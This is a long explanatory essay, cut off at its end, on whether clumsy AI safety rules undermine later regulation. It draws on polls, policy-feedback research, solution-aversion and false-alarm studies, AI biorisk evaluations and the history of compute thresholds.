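# How badly designed or politically tainted AI rules affect the credibility of later AI safety regulation

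## What a clumsy regulatory win is, and why its later effects are disputed

Governments regulate artificial intelligence partly for safety, out of worry that AI systems, especially the most capable ones of their time (frontier models), could help people carry out attacks with many victims or could escape human control. Researchers, campaign groups and some people inside AI companies press legislators for rules against these dangers, but they do not always get the rules they wanted. A clumsy regulatory win is a rule that a government adopts in the name of safety but that is overbroad, badly aimed or politically tainted, whether or not safety advocates asked for it. People who agree about the danger disagree about how such a rule affects later ones. Some think it makes better rules harder to pass. Others think that every rule has faults and that holding out for a faultless one is the worse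 mistake.

In the United States, Congress can pass laws for the whole country, the president can direct federal agencies by executive order, and each of the fifty states can pass its own laws. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the federal government has had to rely on export controls and supply-chain powers instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to a count cited in Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). It is uncertain how many of these laws will last, because Congress can override state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. A draft House bill from one Democrat and one Republican would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption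 of state laws* (2026) reported in June. At the end of November, a privacy group was still contesting every such move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In the European Union, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the governments of the member states amend and adopt them. The main AI law is the AI Act, which applies across the Union and includes a separate regime for general-purpose models. It requires developers to report certain incidents to EU regulators, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds important limits in that duty.

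### Three ways for a rule to be clumsy

An overbroad rule burdens many activities unrelated to the danger it is meant to address. Suppose a state fears that a model might one day help someone make a pathogen, so it requires a licence to train any machine-learning system. The few companies with frontier models would need the licence, but so would a hospital that wants to predict missed appointments and a student building a spam filter.

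A badly aimed rule fails to address the danger, even if it burdens few people. The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* gives an invented example in which a company cannot launch its new model because a federal safety agency objects that it is slightly worse than an earlier version at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. The essay argues that such rules leave less effort for the safety work that matters.

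A politically tainted rule is one that is widely seen as serving a party, a firm or a feud instead of safety. Suppose a governor signs a testing requirement with a threshold that catches one company's model and spares its rival's, and the rival paid for the governor's campaign. The rule would be tainted even if the tests were excellent, because the taint lies in what people believe about the rule's origin. Half the electorate may believe the rule was a favor to the rival while the other half does not.

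One rule can have all three faults, and breadth and bad aim are matters of degree, which makes the label easy to abuse. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, observes that the usual complaints against AI bills (vague terms, an under-resourced enforcer, costs that weigh more on small firms) would apply to any law. A critic who calls a rule overbroad has to show more than these common faults. ECIPE (2024), a Brussels think tank that compared California's approach with the EU's, suggests a workable test, which is whether a law's scope matches its objective. It thinks AI regulation cannot replace privacy or antitrust policy. Curl and Rozenshtein ask a legislature to name the harm first and then the actor best placed to prevent it. They also warn that interventions get blunter further upstream, so a government that regulates chips or models rather than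 particular uses will have to accept some breadth.

### Whose trust, and trust for what

Credibility here means a given audience's readiness to believe a warning and act on it. Five audiences matter, and they judge by different things. Most voters learn about an AI rule through the news and through politicians they already like or dislike. Legislators remember who briefed them and whether the briefing proved accurate. Judges ask whether a legislature or agency had the power to make the rule, so a judge who is convinced of the danger may still strike the rule down. Experts look at the technical basis. Firms look at the cost and at whether the regulator is predictable enough for them to plan. A rule that ruins its sponsors' standing with machine-learning researchers could go unnoticed by the public, and the reverse is just as possible.

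Belief in the danger, support for new rules, and the passage of legislation are separate outcomes, and polls from autumn 2026 show how far they can diverge. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of respondents concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 13% wanted the standards without sharing that concern. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten American adults think the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, yet there is still no comprehensive federal law. Even with this much public support, a clumsy rule could stop later legislation without changing public opinion, for instance by prompting a few well-funded opponents to get involved.

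People may favour regulation in general but dislike a particular rule. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) describes some people who back legal restrictions in principle but find current efforts inadequate or excessive, and others who reject specific rules but trust the wider process of governance. A question about "more regulation" will not identify either group.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government more were also more likely to support AI rules, both soft and strict. If that association is causal, a bungled rule could lower support for later ones without changing anyone's mind about the danger. But the link cannot be very strong. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by The Next Web, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, yet 66% wanted more regulation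 in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator's respondents put most trust in independent experts outside government and industry, which may explain how many of them hold both opinions.

### The two claims

Leicht (2024) makes the clearest case against early and imperfect rules in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, a review of the two years of lobbying that followed the release of ChatGPT. Leicht, a policy specialist who accepts that the risks are real, argues that safety advocates ended those years with little binding law and a weaker position. Warnings that do not come true quickly make later warnings harder to believe. Rules against future dangers add paperwork and reporting duties at once, while their benefits are distant and mostly invisible. Advocates who form alliances to save a bill also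 take on their allies' enemies. When the next bill arrives, opponents of the last one will already know each other and which arguments work. On this account, advocates who lose trust by backing a poor rule will have less of it when the danger is closer and a good rule is achievable.

Leicht's argument assumes that AI becomes dangerous fairly smoothly, with visible harms along the way that would create a better opportunity for legislation. He concedes that the argument is weaker if the change comes in sudden jumps. He also accepts that advocates who believed they had only one chance were right to push, and perhaps should have pushed harder.

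Salib, a law professor, defends the opposite claim against three critics of California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, including Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Mapping AI Policy*. Both state bills would have large AI developers write safety plans and take reasonable care against mass-casualty disasters. Salib grants much of what the critics say about drafting but argues that it doesn't justify rejecting the bills. In his view, rejecting an imperfect law makes sense only if one can describe a better law and has reason to expect a legislature to offer it. He thinks the average AI bill is far worse than these two, so whatever comes next will probably be worse as well, if anything comes at all. Meanwhile, he argues, the technology will keep advancing, and four years without a law is a very long time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) supports him with a separate concern, that opponents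 can use demands for more evidence to stall any action.

Leicht and Salib address somewhat different questions. Leicht considers the harm done by the campaign for a law as well as by the law itself, and one of his main examples, SB 1047, never became law. Salib defends bills that he considers pretty good, and he says that many AI regulations are badly written and misguided. His argument applies to a clumsy rule only where the realistic alternative, including having no rule, is worse. One can therefore consistently hold that a given rule will reduce trust in its supporters and that they should still prefer it to nothing.

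Salib and Leicht disagree about what can be repaired. Salib treats a bad law as correctable, since Congress can still preempt clumsy state laws if they multiply. Leicht worries about damage to reputations and coalitions, which a later law can't undo. ECIPE adds that the consequences of waiting depend on the place. It argues that California faced no immediate harm when it declined to act, whereas delay in the EU might have let member states' rules diverge and split the single market.

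The disputed process is what political scientists call policy feedback, the effect of an adopted policy on the later politics of the same issue. Feedback is self-reinforcing when the policy builds support for itself and self-undermining when it erodes that support. Leicht predicts that early AI rules will be self-undermining. Salib's argument holds even if they are not self-reinforcing, as long as any erosion of support does less harm than the gap in the law.

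### Why the effect is hard to see

To know what a clumsy rule did, researchers would have to compare the country that adopted it with the same country, in the same years, without it, which is impossible. They can observe only the rule and what followed, and a shift in attitudes may have caused both. Suppose people die after following a chatbot's advice, a legislature rushes through a sloppy law, and two years later the public wants stricter rules than before. The law may have accustomed people to regulation, or the deaths may have frightened them. If the deaths were the cause, people would have wanted stricter rules even without the law, perhaps more strongly, because the law may have annoyed them.

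Before-and-after surveys are the most common evidence on AI and the weakest. Navigator's 66% is six points higher than its figure for December 2025, but those ten months included new models, new laws, layoffs and an election campaign. Without a comparison group, the rise cannot be attributed to any one of them. People also seem to judge who is in charge at least as much as any rule. In 2024, according to Pew Research Center, 62% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats, at 70% against 54%. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that this had reversed by February 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The reversal weakens The Next Web's plausible suggestion that Washington's failure to produce a coherent framework had registered with the public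 by 2026. A survey gives better evidence when a rule happens to come out while interviews are under way, because few other things can change between one week's answers and the next.

A comparison of exposed and unexposed groups does better. Researchers take the change in places that got the rule and subtract the change in places that did not:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

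In an invented example, support for AI regulation rises from 60% to 66% in states with a new law and from 58% to 62% in states without one, so the law's estimated effect is two points, the difference between the two increases. This assumes that support would have risen equally in both groups without the law, but states that pass AI laws may be states where opinion was already moving faster. To limit this problem, researchers compare similar places separated by a nearly accidental boundary. *The Affordable Care Act and Mass Policy Feedbacks* (Campbell 2020), a review of research on the 2010 US health insurance law, describes a study of neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, where one state had expanded public insurance for the poor and the other had not. Voter turnout among people eligible for the insurance rose on the expanding side, but the increase faded. The review also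 notes that when governors endorsed the health law, support rose in nearby states too. This problem must be worse for AI, because a California rule on frontier models makes national news and binds companies whose products people use everywhere, so it is hard to find anyone unexposed to it.

Randomised experiments remove the problem of prior differences by assigning people to groups by chance. One experiment in Campbell's review comes close to a test of political taint. It sent some people who needed health insurance to the government's website and others to a private one, and Republicans were less likely to sign up through the government's. For AI, most experiments vary a message. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* discusses a trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to messages about different AI harms and measured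 their willingness to act. Such a trial can measure belief and support but not effects on the laws countries pass, since researchers cannot randomly assign laws to countries. Reading a paragraph about an invented rule is also a poor substitute for living under a real one for five years.

That last weakness is common. Campbell argues that most causal studies assume a policy works on people like a switch, and that they end too early. They measure how the policy changes attitudes but not how the changed attitudes lead to the next policy. Leicht and Salib disagree mostly about that second step.

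The remaining evidence comes from case histories. A single well-documented case can refute a claim that clumsy rules always or never cause a backlash. It can also establish the order of events and sometimes the motive, as when legislators explain on the record that they are voting against a bill because of what happened with the last one. It cannot show how often this happens, how large the effect was, or what the same legislators would have done otherwise. Leicht's essay is evidence of this kind, from an informed observer estimating what would have happened without the lobbying, and Salib's expectation that worse laws would follow is a forecast. Campbell reports a further criticism of older research on policy feedback, that scholars picked cases in which feedback had visibly occurred and then looked backwards for the cause. Anyone who draws lessons from notorious regulations runs the same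 risk, because historians rarely write about a clumsy rule that nobody fought over and that a legislature quietly amended three years later.

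## How a bad rule can change belief in the danger

People who do not follow AI closely may judge the danger partly by what governments do about it. Suppose someone gives the danger a 40% chance of being real, and then reads about a new safety rule that hits one firm and spares equally capable products from its rivals. She asks herself how likely a government would be to write such a rule if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. She puts the chance at 0.2 if the danger is real, since officials who feared a disaster would have reason to cover every product that could cause one, and at 0.4 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives her new belief:

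belief after = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 25%

The numbers are made up for illustration. Only the ratio between 0.2 and 0.4 changes her belief. If she thinks a one-firm rule is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, she stays at 40%, however much she dislikes the rule. If she thinks it is twice as likely when the danger is real, she goes up to 57%. So a critic who expects a tainted rule to discredit the danger has to show both that the rule is tainted and that officials play favourites less when they face a real threat. The second claim is doubtful, since governments have handed out corrupt contracts in real wars. The 2026 federal order on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, made this a practical question.

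A bad rule can reduce trust in the people who gave the warning without changing belief in the danger. Suppose the same reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the campaigners behind the rule are sincere. She also thinks opportunists would have a 50% chance of pushing for a one-firm rule and sincere campaigners a 10% chance, whether or not the danger is real. When they push for one, her trust in them drops from 70% to 32%, but her belief in the danger stays at 40%.

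The loss of trust affects her belief in the danger when the campaigners next raise an alarm. Suppose sincere campaigners would raise it with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, while opportunists would raise it with probability 0.8 either way. With her earlier trust, the new alarm would have raised her belief from 40% to 58%, but with her reduced trust it raises it only to 47%. Her belief stays at 40% until the second alarm, so a poll about the danger taken between the rule and that alarm would not detect the loss of trust.

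### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argue that many people become more inclined to deny a problem when they find the proposed solution threatening. On this account, disliking a rule can lower a person's estimate of the danger it addresses. They tested the idea in four studies, three on environmental questions and one on crime.

In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a policy based on a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others evaluated one based on the free market, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who saw the regulatory policy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who saw the free-market policy,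 according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014). Democrats' belief did not differ between the two versions.

Campbell and Kay looked for the same tendency on the political left by asking about violent home break-ins. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws rather than tighter ones. This finding counts against the view that conservatives are simply more hostile to science, and it suggests that a badly designed rule will lower belief in the danger mainly among people who already dislike that type of rule.

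A difference of 33 points is very large for a short text to produce, and the samples were small. The experiments that Duke University describes each had between 120 and 188 participants, drawn from both parties. If 30 Republicans had read each version of the climate text, the usual margin of error on the difference would have been about 23 points either way, so it would have been hard to rule out a true effect as small as 10 points. Duke noted that the researchers wanted larger samples and more specific methods.

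It is also unclear what the 22% figure reflects. A Republican who gave a low estimate of warming may have doubted the science, or may have used the question to express opposition to the tax. A respondent could also have reasonably inferred that people who want more regulation have a motive to exaggerate, and so given less weight to a warning that came with a demand for regulation. The experiment cannot separate that inference from wishful thinking, though the difference may not matter to an advocate who fails to persuade the listener either way.

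Later work gives the idea some support. *Not My Pandemic* (2021), an experiment with 438 Americans, applied it to COVID-19. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the text highlighted government regulation. When it highlighted market-oriented solutions, liberals became less willing to support emergency authorisation of the vaccines. The liberals' response was a change in support for a policy, which is easier to explain than a change in belief about a virus. The experiment did not repeat the original test, so it does not confirm the 33-point result.

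Correlational data cannot show whether disliking a remedy makes people doubt the problem. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) measured belief in climate change and support for either a cap-and-trade scheme or a carbon tax whose revenue the government would return. Belief accounted for about 40% of the variation in support among Republicans, compared with 15% among Democrats. Republicans' dislike of the policies could be weakening their belief, or their doubts about climate change could be reducing their support, and the researchers acknowledge that both readings fit the data.

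Failed replications of related findings give a reason for caution. According to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replication attempts, Voit and colleagues tried in 2026 to repeat a well-known finding that environmental appeals work better on conservatives when they invoke conservative values. In two studies, the appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. Another entry, FORRT's *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*, lists a failed replication for messages that compare the present environment with the past. Neither replication tested solution aversion, but both tested short texts meant to change conservatives' minds about the environment.

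According to a summary of reviews by the Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, a climate message changes the mind of one in every 43 people who see it on average, or a little over two percentage points. The lab still thinks free-market policies may be among the better ways to reach conservatives. Campbell and Kay's 33-point effect is about fourteen times the lab's average, though the two figures measure different things. A large, exact repeat of the 2014 experiment would probably find a much smaller effect in the same direction.

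The theory predicts that AI rules will weaken belief in the danger only among people who dislike the rules, and the Quinnipiac poll suggests that few Americans currently dislike AI safety rules in general. A clumsy rule could still create that dislike, most likely among machine-learning researchers. A licence requirement for every training run would affect them personally, and many would have to give up projects they know to be harmless. Their doubts could then influence legislators, who consult them about whether the danger is real.

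### The warner's standing

Several experiments measured trust in a scientist who recommends a policy, whose position is closer to that of an AI safety advocate. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper opinion piece by an invented expert, Dr Wilson, about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another added a mild proposal; for flu, this was a law to put up signs about hand-washing in restaurants and public buildings. A third added a disputed proposal instead, which for flu was a law requiring every American to get a flu shot each year. Participants rated his credibility on an eight-point scale.

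Proposing the flu mandate lowered Dr Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points compared with proposing nothing, a small to moderate loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The disputed climate proposal made no difference (0.01 points), the one on marijuana made no reliable difference, and the one on severe weather raised his credibility by 0.26. Mild proposals on severe weather and climate raised it by almost 0.3. These results give little support to the common advice that scientists should never recommend policy, and in some cases he was less credible when he proposed nothing. People seem to have considered his motives, since much of the effect on his credibility came through whether they thought he wanted to serve the public and whether they thought he wanted to persuade it.

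Another experiment, with a fictional Dr Wilson, had much the same result. His credibility hardly changed when he advocated action on climate change, and it fell slightly only when he called for more nuclear power plants, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Both experiments tested the effect of proposing a policy. Once a flu mandate is in force, with fines, exemptions and stories about people who lost their jobs, its sponsors might lose far more than 0.38 points, or they might lose nothing after everyone has got used to it.

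Belief in a danger and trust in the scientists who warn of it can also fall together. Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), in *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, gave 1,915 Americans messages about climate change, some of which recommended changes in personal behaviour or new laws. Recommendations about personal behaviour lowered trust in climate scientists, belief that climate change was speeding up, and willingness to support candidates who favoured climate action. Attributing the message to a climate scientist made no difference. If that result carries over to AI, advocates of safety regulation risk more from rules on how ordinary people may use a chatbot than from rules on how a few companies must test a model.

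### When precaution raises the alarm

A rule may also have the opposite effect and strengthen belief in the danger. If a government moves phone masts away from schools, parents may conclude that the masts are dangerous because they see no other reason to move them. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested this in *The precautionary principle and risk perception*. In two experiments, they gave people information about mobile telephony and told some of them about precautionary measures against its electromagnetic fields. Although governments usually adopt such measures to calm the public, people who read about them tended to see a greater risk, and they had less trust in how well the authorities were protecting public health.

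These readers assumed that precautions are more likely when a danger is real, so their belief in the danger rose even as their trust fell. A rule can therefore make a warning more convincing while reducing trust in the institution behind it.

Wiedemann and a larger group of colleagues repeated the test in nine countries for *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (2013), varying the type of measure and how the text presented it. The effect was weaker and less consistent than in 2005, and it differed from country to country. They found only partial support for the claim that news of precautions increases perceived risk, and none for officials' hope that it reduces concern.

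This offers advocates little reassurance. Most people had barely considered the danger of mobile phone masts, so a measure against them was news. Most Americans have by now heard that AI might be dangerous, and one more state law adds little to that. The effect also depends on people seeing the rule as a precaution. People who see it as a favour to a company can explain it without supposing that there is any danger.

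### What false alarms do

If an overbroad rule treats many harmless products as dangerous, people can gradually start to ignore warnings about later ones, like the villagers in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. The best evidence on whether people really do this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes harm more people in areas with more false alarms. They calculated each area's false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings with no tornado, and estimated how deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 varied with it, allowing for other differences between the storms and the places they hit. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to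 32% more.

This evidence shows how people behaved when their lives were at stake, which a survey cannot do, but it doesn't show what the victims were thinking. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) supplied part of that in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. They also found that residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. But the residents' impressions of how often warnings failed had little to do with the true ratio. Either false alarms made residents complacent without their knowing how frequent those alarms were, or something else about those counties was responsible.

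*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, found no such effect. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would act. Survey respondents may exaggerate their prudence, so this does not disprove the casualty figures. But even Simmons and Sutter's higher estimates show only a weaker response to warnings, not the complete disregard in the fable.

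Forecasters cannot solve this problem just by issuing fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter estimated that longer notice of a tornado saves about as many lives as a comparable cut in false alarms, so a weather service that traded one for the other would gain little. AI regulators face a similar choice when they decide how capable a model must be before a rule covers it. A higher threshold covers fewer harmless models but makes it more likely that the rule misses a dangerous one.

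Tornado warnings differ from AI warnings in other ways too. A tornado warning expires within the hour, everyone can see whether the tornado came, and the next warning usually follows within a season. A warning about AI may have no expiry date, and hardly anyone has been able to learn from dozens of them. A single well-known false alarm, such as the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came, may be a better guide to the effect of a similar mistake about AI.

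### The warnings about AI and pathogens

Leicht believes that a false alarm has already hurt AI safety advocates. To justify strict rules on technology that did not yet exist, they had to describe vividly what it might do. Their written work usually presented these disasters as unlikely but worth preparing for. In short meetings with busy officials and in news reports, those hedges were lost, and people remembered the disasters. Leicht's main example is the warning that AI could help people develop pathogens. He argues that it made some decision-makers see that risk as much more urgent than was justified, and that the advocates who had relied on it lost credibility when tests suggested that current models added little.

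The missing hedges greatly affect how much trust an advocate should lose when no disaster follows a warning. Suppose an official sees a 50% chance that the advocate knows what he is talking about and a 50% chance that there is no danger at all. If the advocate put the chance of a disaster within two years at 10%, two years without one should lower the official's confidence in him only to 47%. If the official misremembers the warning as 90%, the same two years should lower it to 9%.

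When Leicht wrote, at the end of 2024, the published evidence did look weak. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reported a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, gains too small to distinguish from chance.

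Within six months the companies had stopped giving such reassurance. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against biological and other mass-casualty weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In one Anthropic trial, people using the model wrote bioweapon acquisition plans that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its own high-risk safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts published in February 2026, noted that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out such harm.

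None of this proves that the early warnings were right. "We cannot rule it out" describes the limits of a test, and a company can have commercial reasons to present its product as powerful. Producing a working pathogen also takes much more than a good plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent weeks in a laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Only about one in twenty of those with language models completed the core sequence, and the group with only the internet did no worse. The model users did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial used models from summer 2025, so it provides little evidence about later ones.

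An official who dismissed the pathogen warnings in 2024 was relying on tests of models that were soon out of date. If the official also stopped listening to the people who gave the warnings, the loss of trust did its damage in 2025, just when the companies' own tests had begun to give more reason for concern. That would support Leicht's point about credibility but undermine his choice of the pathogen warnings as an example of a false alarm. He does not measure how many officials changed their minds or for how long.

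Defenders of the advocates reply that critics who accuse them of crying wolf seldom name a failed prediction. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a one-sentence statement two months later ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but neither gave a date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in five to twenty years, so no one can fairly call that forecast wrong before 2043. OpenAI did hold back its GPT-2 model in 2019, but over concerns about misinformation and other everyday misuse. People can demand regulation without predicting disaster, just as they insure their houses without predicting a fire, but critics often treat the demand as a forecast.

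A warning can also lose credibility because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits, and when January 2000 passed quietly, many people concluded that the "millennium bug" had been a panic. Sceptics answer that some countries that prepared much less had little trouble either. The same argument about AI regulation will be impossible to settle, because when a safety rule works, there is no visible harm to show that it was needed.

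The defence answers the charge of failed predictions, but it does less for advocates' reputation among people who never read the letters. Warnings without a date are hard to refute, which also gives sceptics a reason to distrust them. Some advocates worried in 2023 that the alarm had spread too early. They feared that by 2028, with no catastrophe and plenty of useful products, politicians who had spoken up would feel foolish just as the risk became acute. Others expected AI to keep astonishing people, so that nobody would remember the warnings as silly. So far the second group has been closer to the truth in the United States, where most respondents to the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival. Officials and experts could have concluded otherwise, which a national poll would not show.

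### How compute thresholds aged

Advocates are most exposed to the charge of crying wolf where they put a number into a rule. Most proposals for frontier AI rules identify the models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For language models, a standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

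Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Regulators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while nobody can know what dangerous abilities a model has until the model exists.

In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed a category of general-purpose models that might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, and set its lower limit at 10^23 training operations. It wanted outside audits, strong security and a promise to halt or withdraw any model that the developer could not show to be "absolutely trustworthy". But Meta had already released Llama 2 that summer for anyone to download, and people were running it at home without incident. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to about 8 ×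 10^23 operations, eight times the limit. The Future Society had not predicted that Llama 2 would cause a disaster, but anyone who wanted to show that safety advocates were afraid of ordinary software could cite the proposal as an example.

Governments chose higher thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10^25. At the time, GPT-4 was about the only model above the EU threshold. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty. The threshold now covered many models well behind the frontier, although the law had not changed. A rule can become overbroad after its adoption, and people who encounter it later may assume that its drafters always meant to regulate so widely.

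The same number also lets more and more capable models through. Developers keep finding ways to get equal performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range from five to fourteen. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start takes an eighth as much two years later:

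10^26 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, competed with the leading American models. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer after training, and that computation does not count towards the threshold.

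A fixed threshold therefore gives people who disagree with each other grounds to criticise the rule. Opponents of California's SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, argued that size is a poor sign of danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. Someone who hears both complaints may reasonably conclude that the drafters did not know which models were dangerous.

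Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend a narrower use of the measure. They would use it to choose which models to examine more closely, and base decisions about safeguards on tests of what a model can do. On this view, a harmless model above the threshold is not a false alarm, because the threshold only triggers an examination. That distinction is easier to preserve in a law than in a newspaper headline, and it depends on the examination being inexpensive.

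Legislators can also plan for a compute threshold to become outdated. The cost condition in SB 1047 would have automatically exempted models of a given size as computing became cheaper, including dangerous ones. The AI Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold carries no systemic risk, and lets the European Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it. These powers protect the law's credibility only if the Commission uses them before the models that the threshold misclassifies become better known than the rule itself.

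## How a costly rule organises its opponents

A rule can make later rules harder to pass even if nobody changes their mind about the dangers of AI, because the people it burdens have a reason to organise. Suppose a state requires a licence for every training run, and a hospital has to pay a fee and wait three months before it can train a model to predict missed appointments. The hospital knows which law caused the delay and which governor signed it. It belongs to an association that already employs a lobbyist, so it can complain with little effort. A candidate who needs an issue promises to repeal the law. When the legislature takes up its next AI bill, the association opposes it from the first hearing, whatever the bill contains.

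This is self-undermining feedback, and it can fail at any step. Firms may pass on the cost in their prices, so that customers never connect it with the law. The losers may blame the wrong government, be too poor and scattered to organise, or find no politician who gains by helping them. The feedback happens most easily when a rule brings unexpected losses to groups that are already organised. Politicians have an incentive to take up their cause, since voters tend to resent a loss more than they appreciate an equal gain. AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to this feedback because their costs are much easier to see than their benefits.

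An unpopular safety rule can lead lawmakers to restrict later ones, as happened in the United States in the 1970s. Federal rules led carmakers to fit most 1974 models with a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned such requirements before the end of 1974. In the same law, Congress gave itself the power to veto future rules that called for anything other than seat belts, such as air bags. The backlash did not require drivers to doubt that crashes kill people.

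### Which rules provoke it

The political scientist Eric Patashnik collected many such cases in his book *Countermobilization* (2023). In a podcast interview, Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), he says that a lasting backlash needs motives, means and opportunities. People have a motive when a policy burdens a region or an organised group, benefits someone they consider undeserving, or threatens values or institutions they care about. They also need money, political knowledge and allies, above all a political party, who see an advantage in amplifying the complaint.

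Each kind of clumsy rule described earlier produces something on this list. An overbroad rule imposes costs on groups that would otherwise have ignored the subject, such as hospitals and universities, which have members and friends in every legislator's district. A politically tainted rule benefits a favoured rival that doesn't deserve it. A badly aimed rule may anger no more people than a good one would, but it gives nobody a benefit worth defending against opponents.

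A well-aimed frontier AI rule puts nearly all its costs on a handful of firms, but those firms are among the richest in the world and can take their case to Congress, fifty state capitals, the courts and the White House. Narrowing a rule therefore reduces the number of its opponents but not necessarily their power.

Backlash is not inevitable. Patashnik's *Countermobilization* also examines policies that provoked none, including a costly bailout of savings banks and the extension of welfare benefits to people with drug convictions (reviewed in SoRelle, 2025). SoRelle admires the book but thinks its definition of backlash covers too much ordinary politics. Groups facing concentrated costs usually lobby against them, and she finds it unclear what calling this a backlash adds. She would consider reserving the word for reactions to a loss of status.

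Her objection applies strongly to AI. Companies routinely lobby against rules that would cost them money, so lobbying against a testing requirement counts as backlash only if the requirement made the company, or someone else, more hostile than before. Patashnik's evidence that backlash has spread since the 1960s, from civil rights to nearly every domestic issue, comes from more than two thousand *New York Times* articles, so it partly reflects how readily journalists use the word.

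### Wind turbines in Ontario

The best measurements of how a costly policy affects votes come from environmental policy. In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario passed a law that guaranteed wind companies long-term contracts and took away municipalities' power to refuse turbines. Dalton McGuinty, the province's premier, later said that leaving the decision to local authorities would effectively have kept the industry out. Overriding municipalities made the policy work, but it also left residents with no way to object except at an election.

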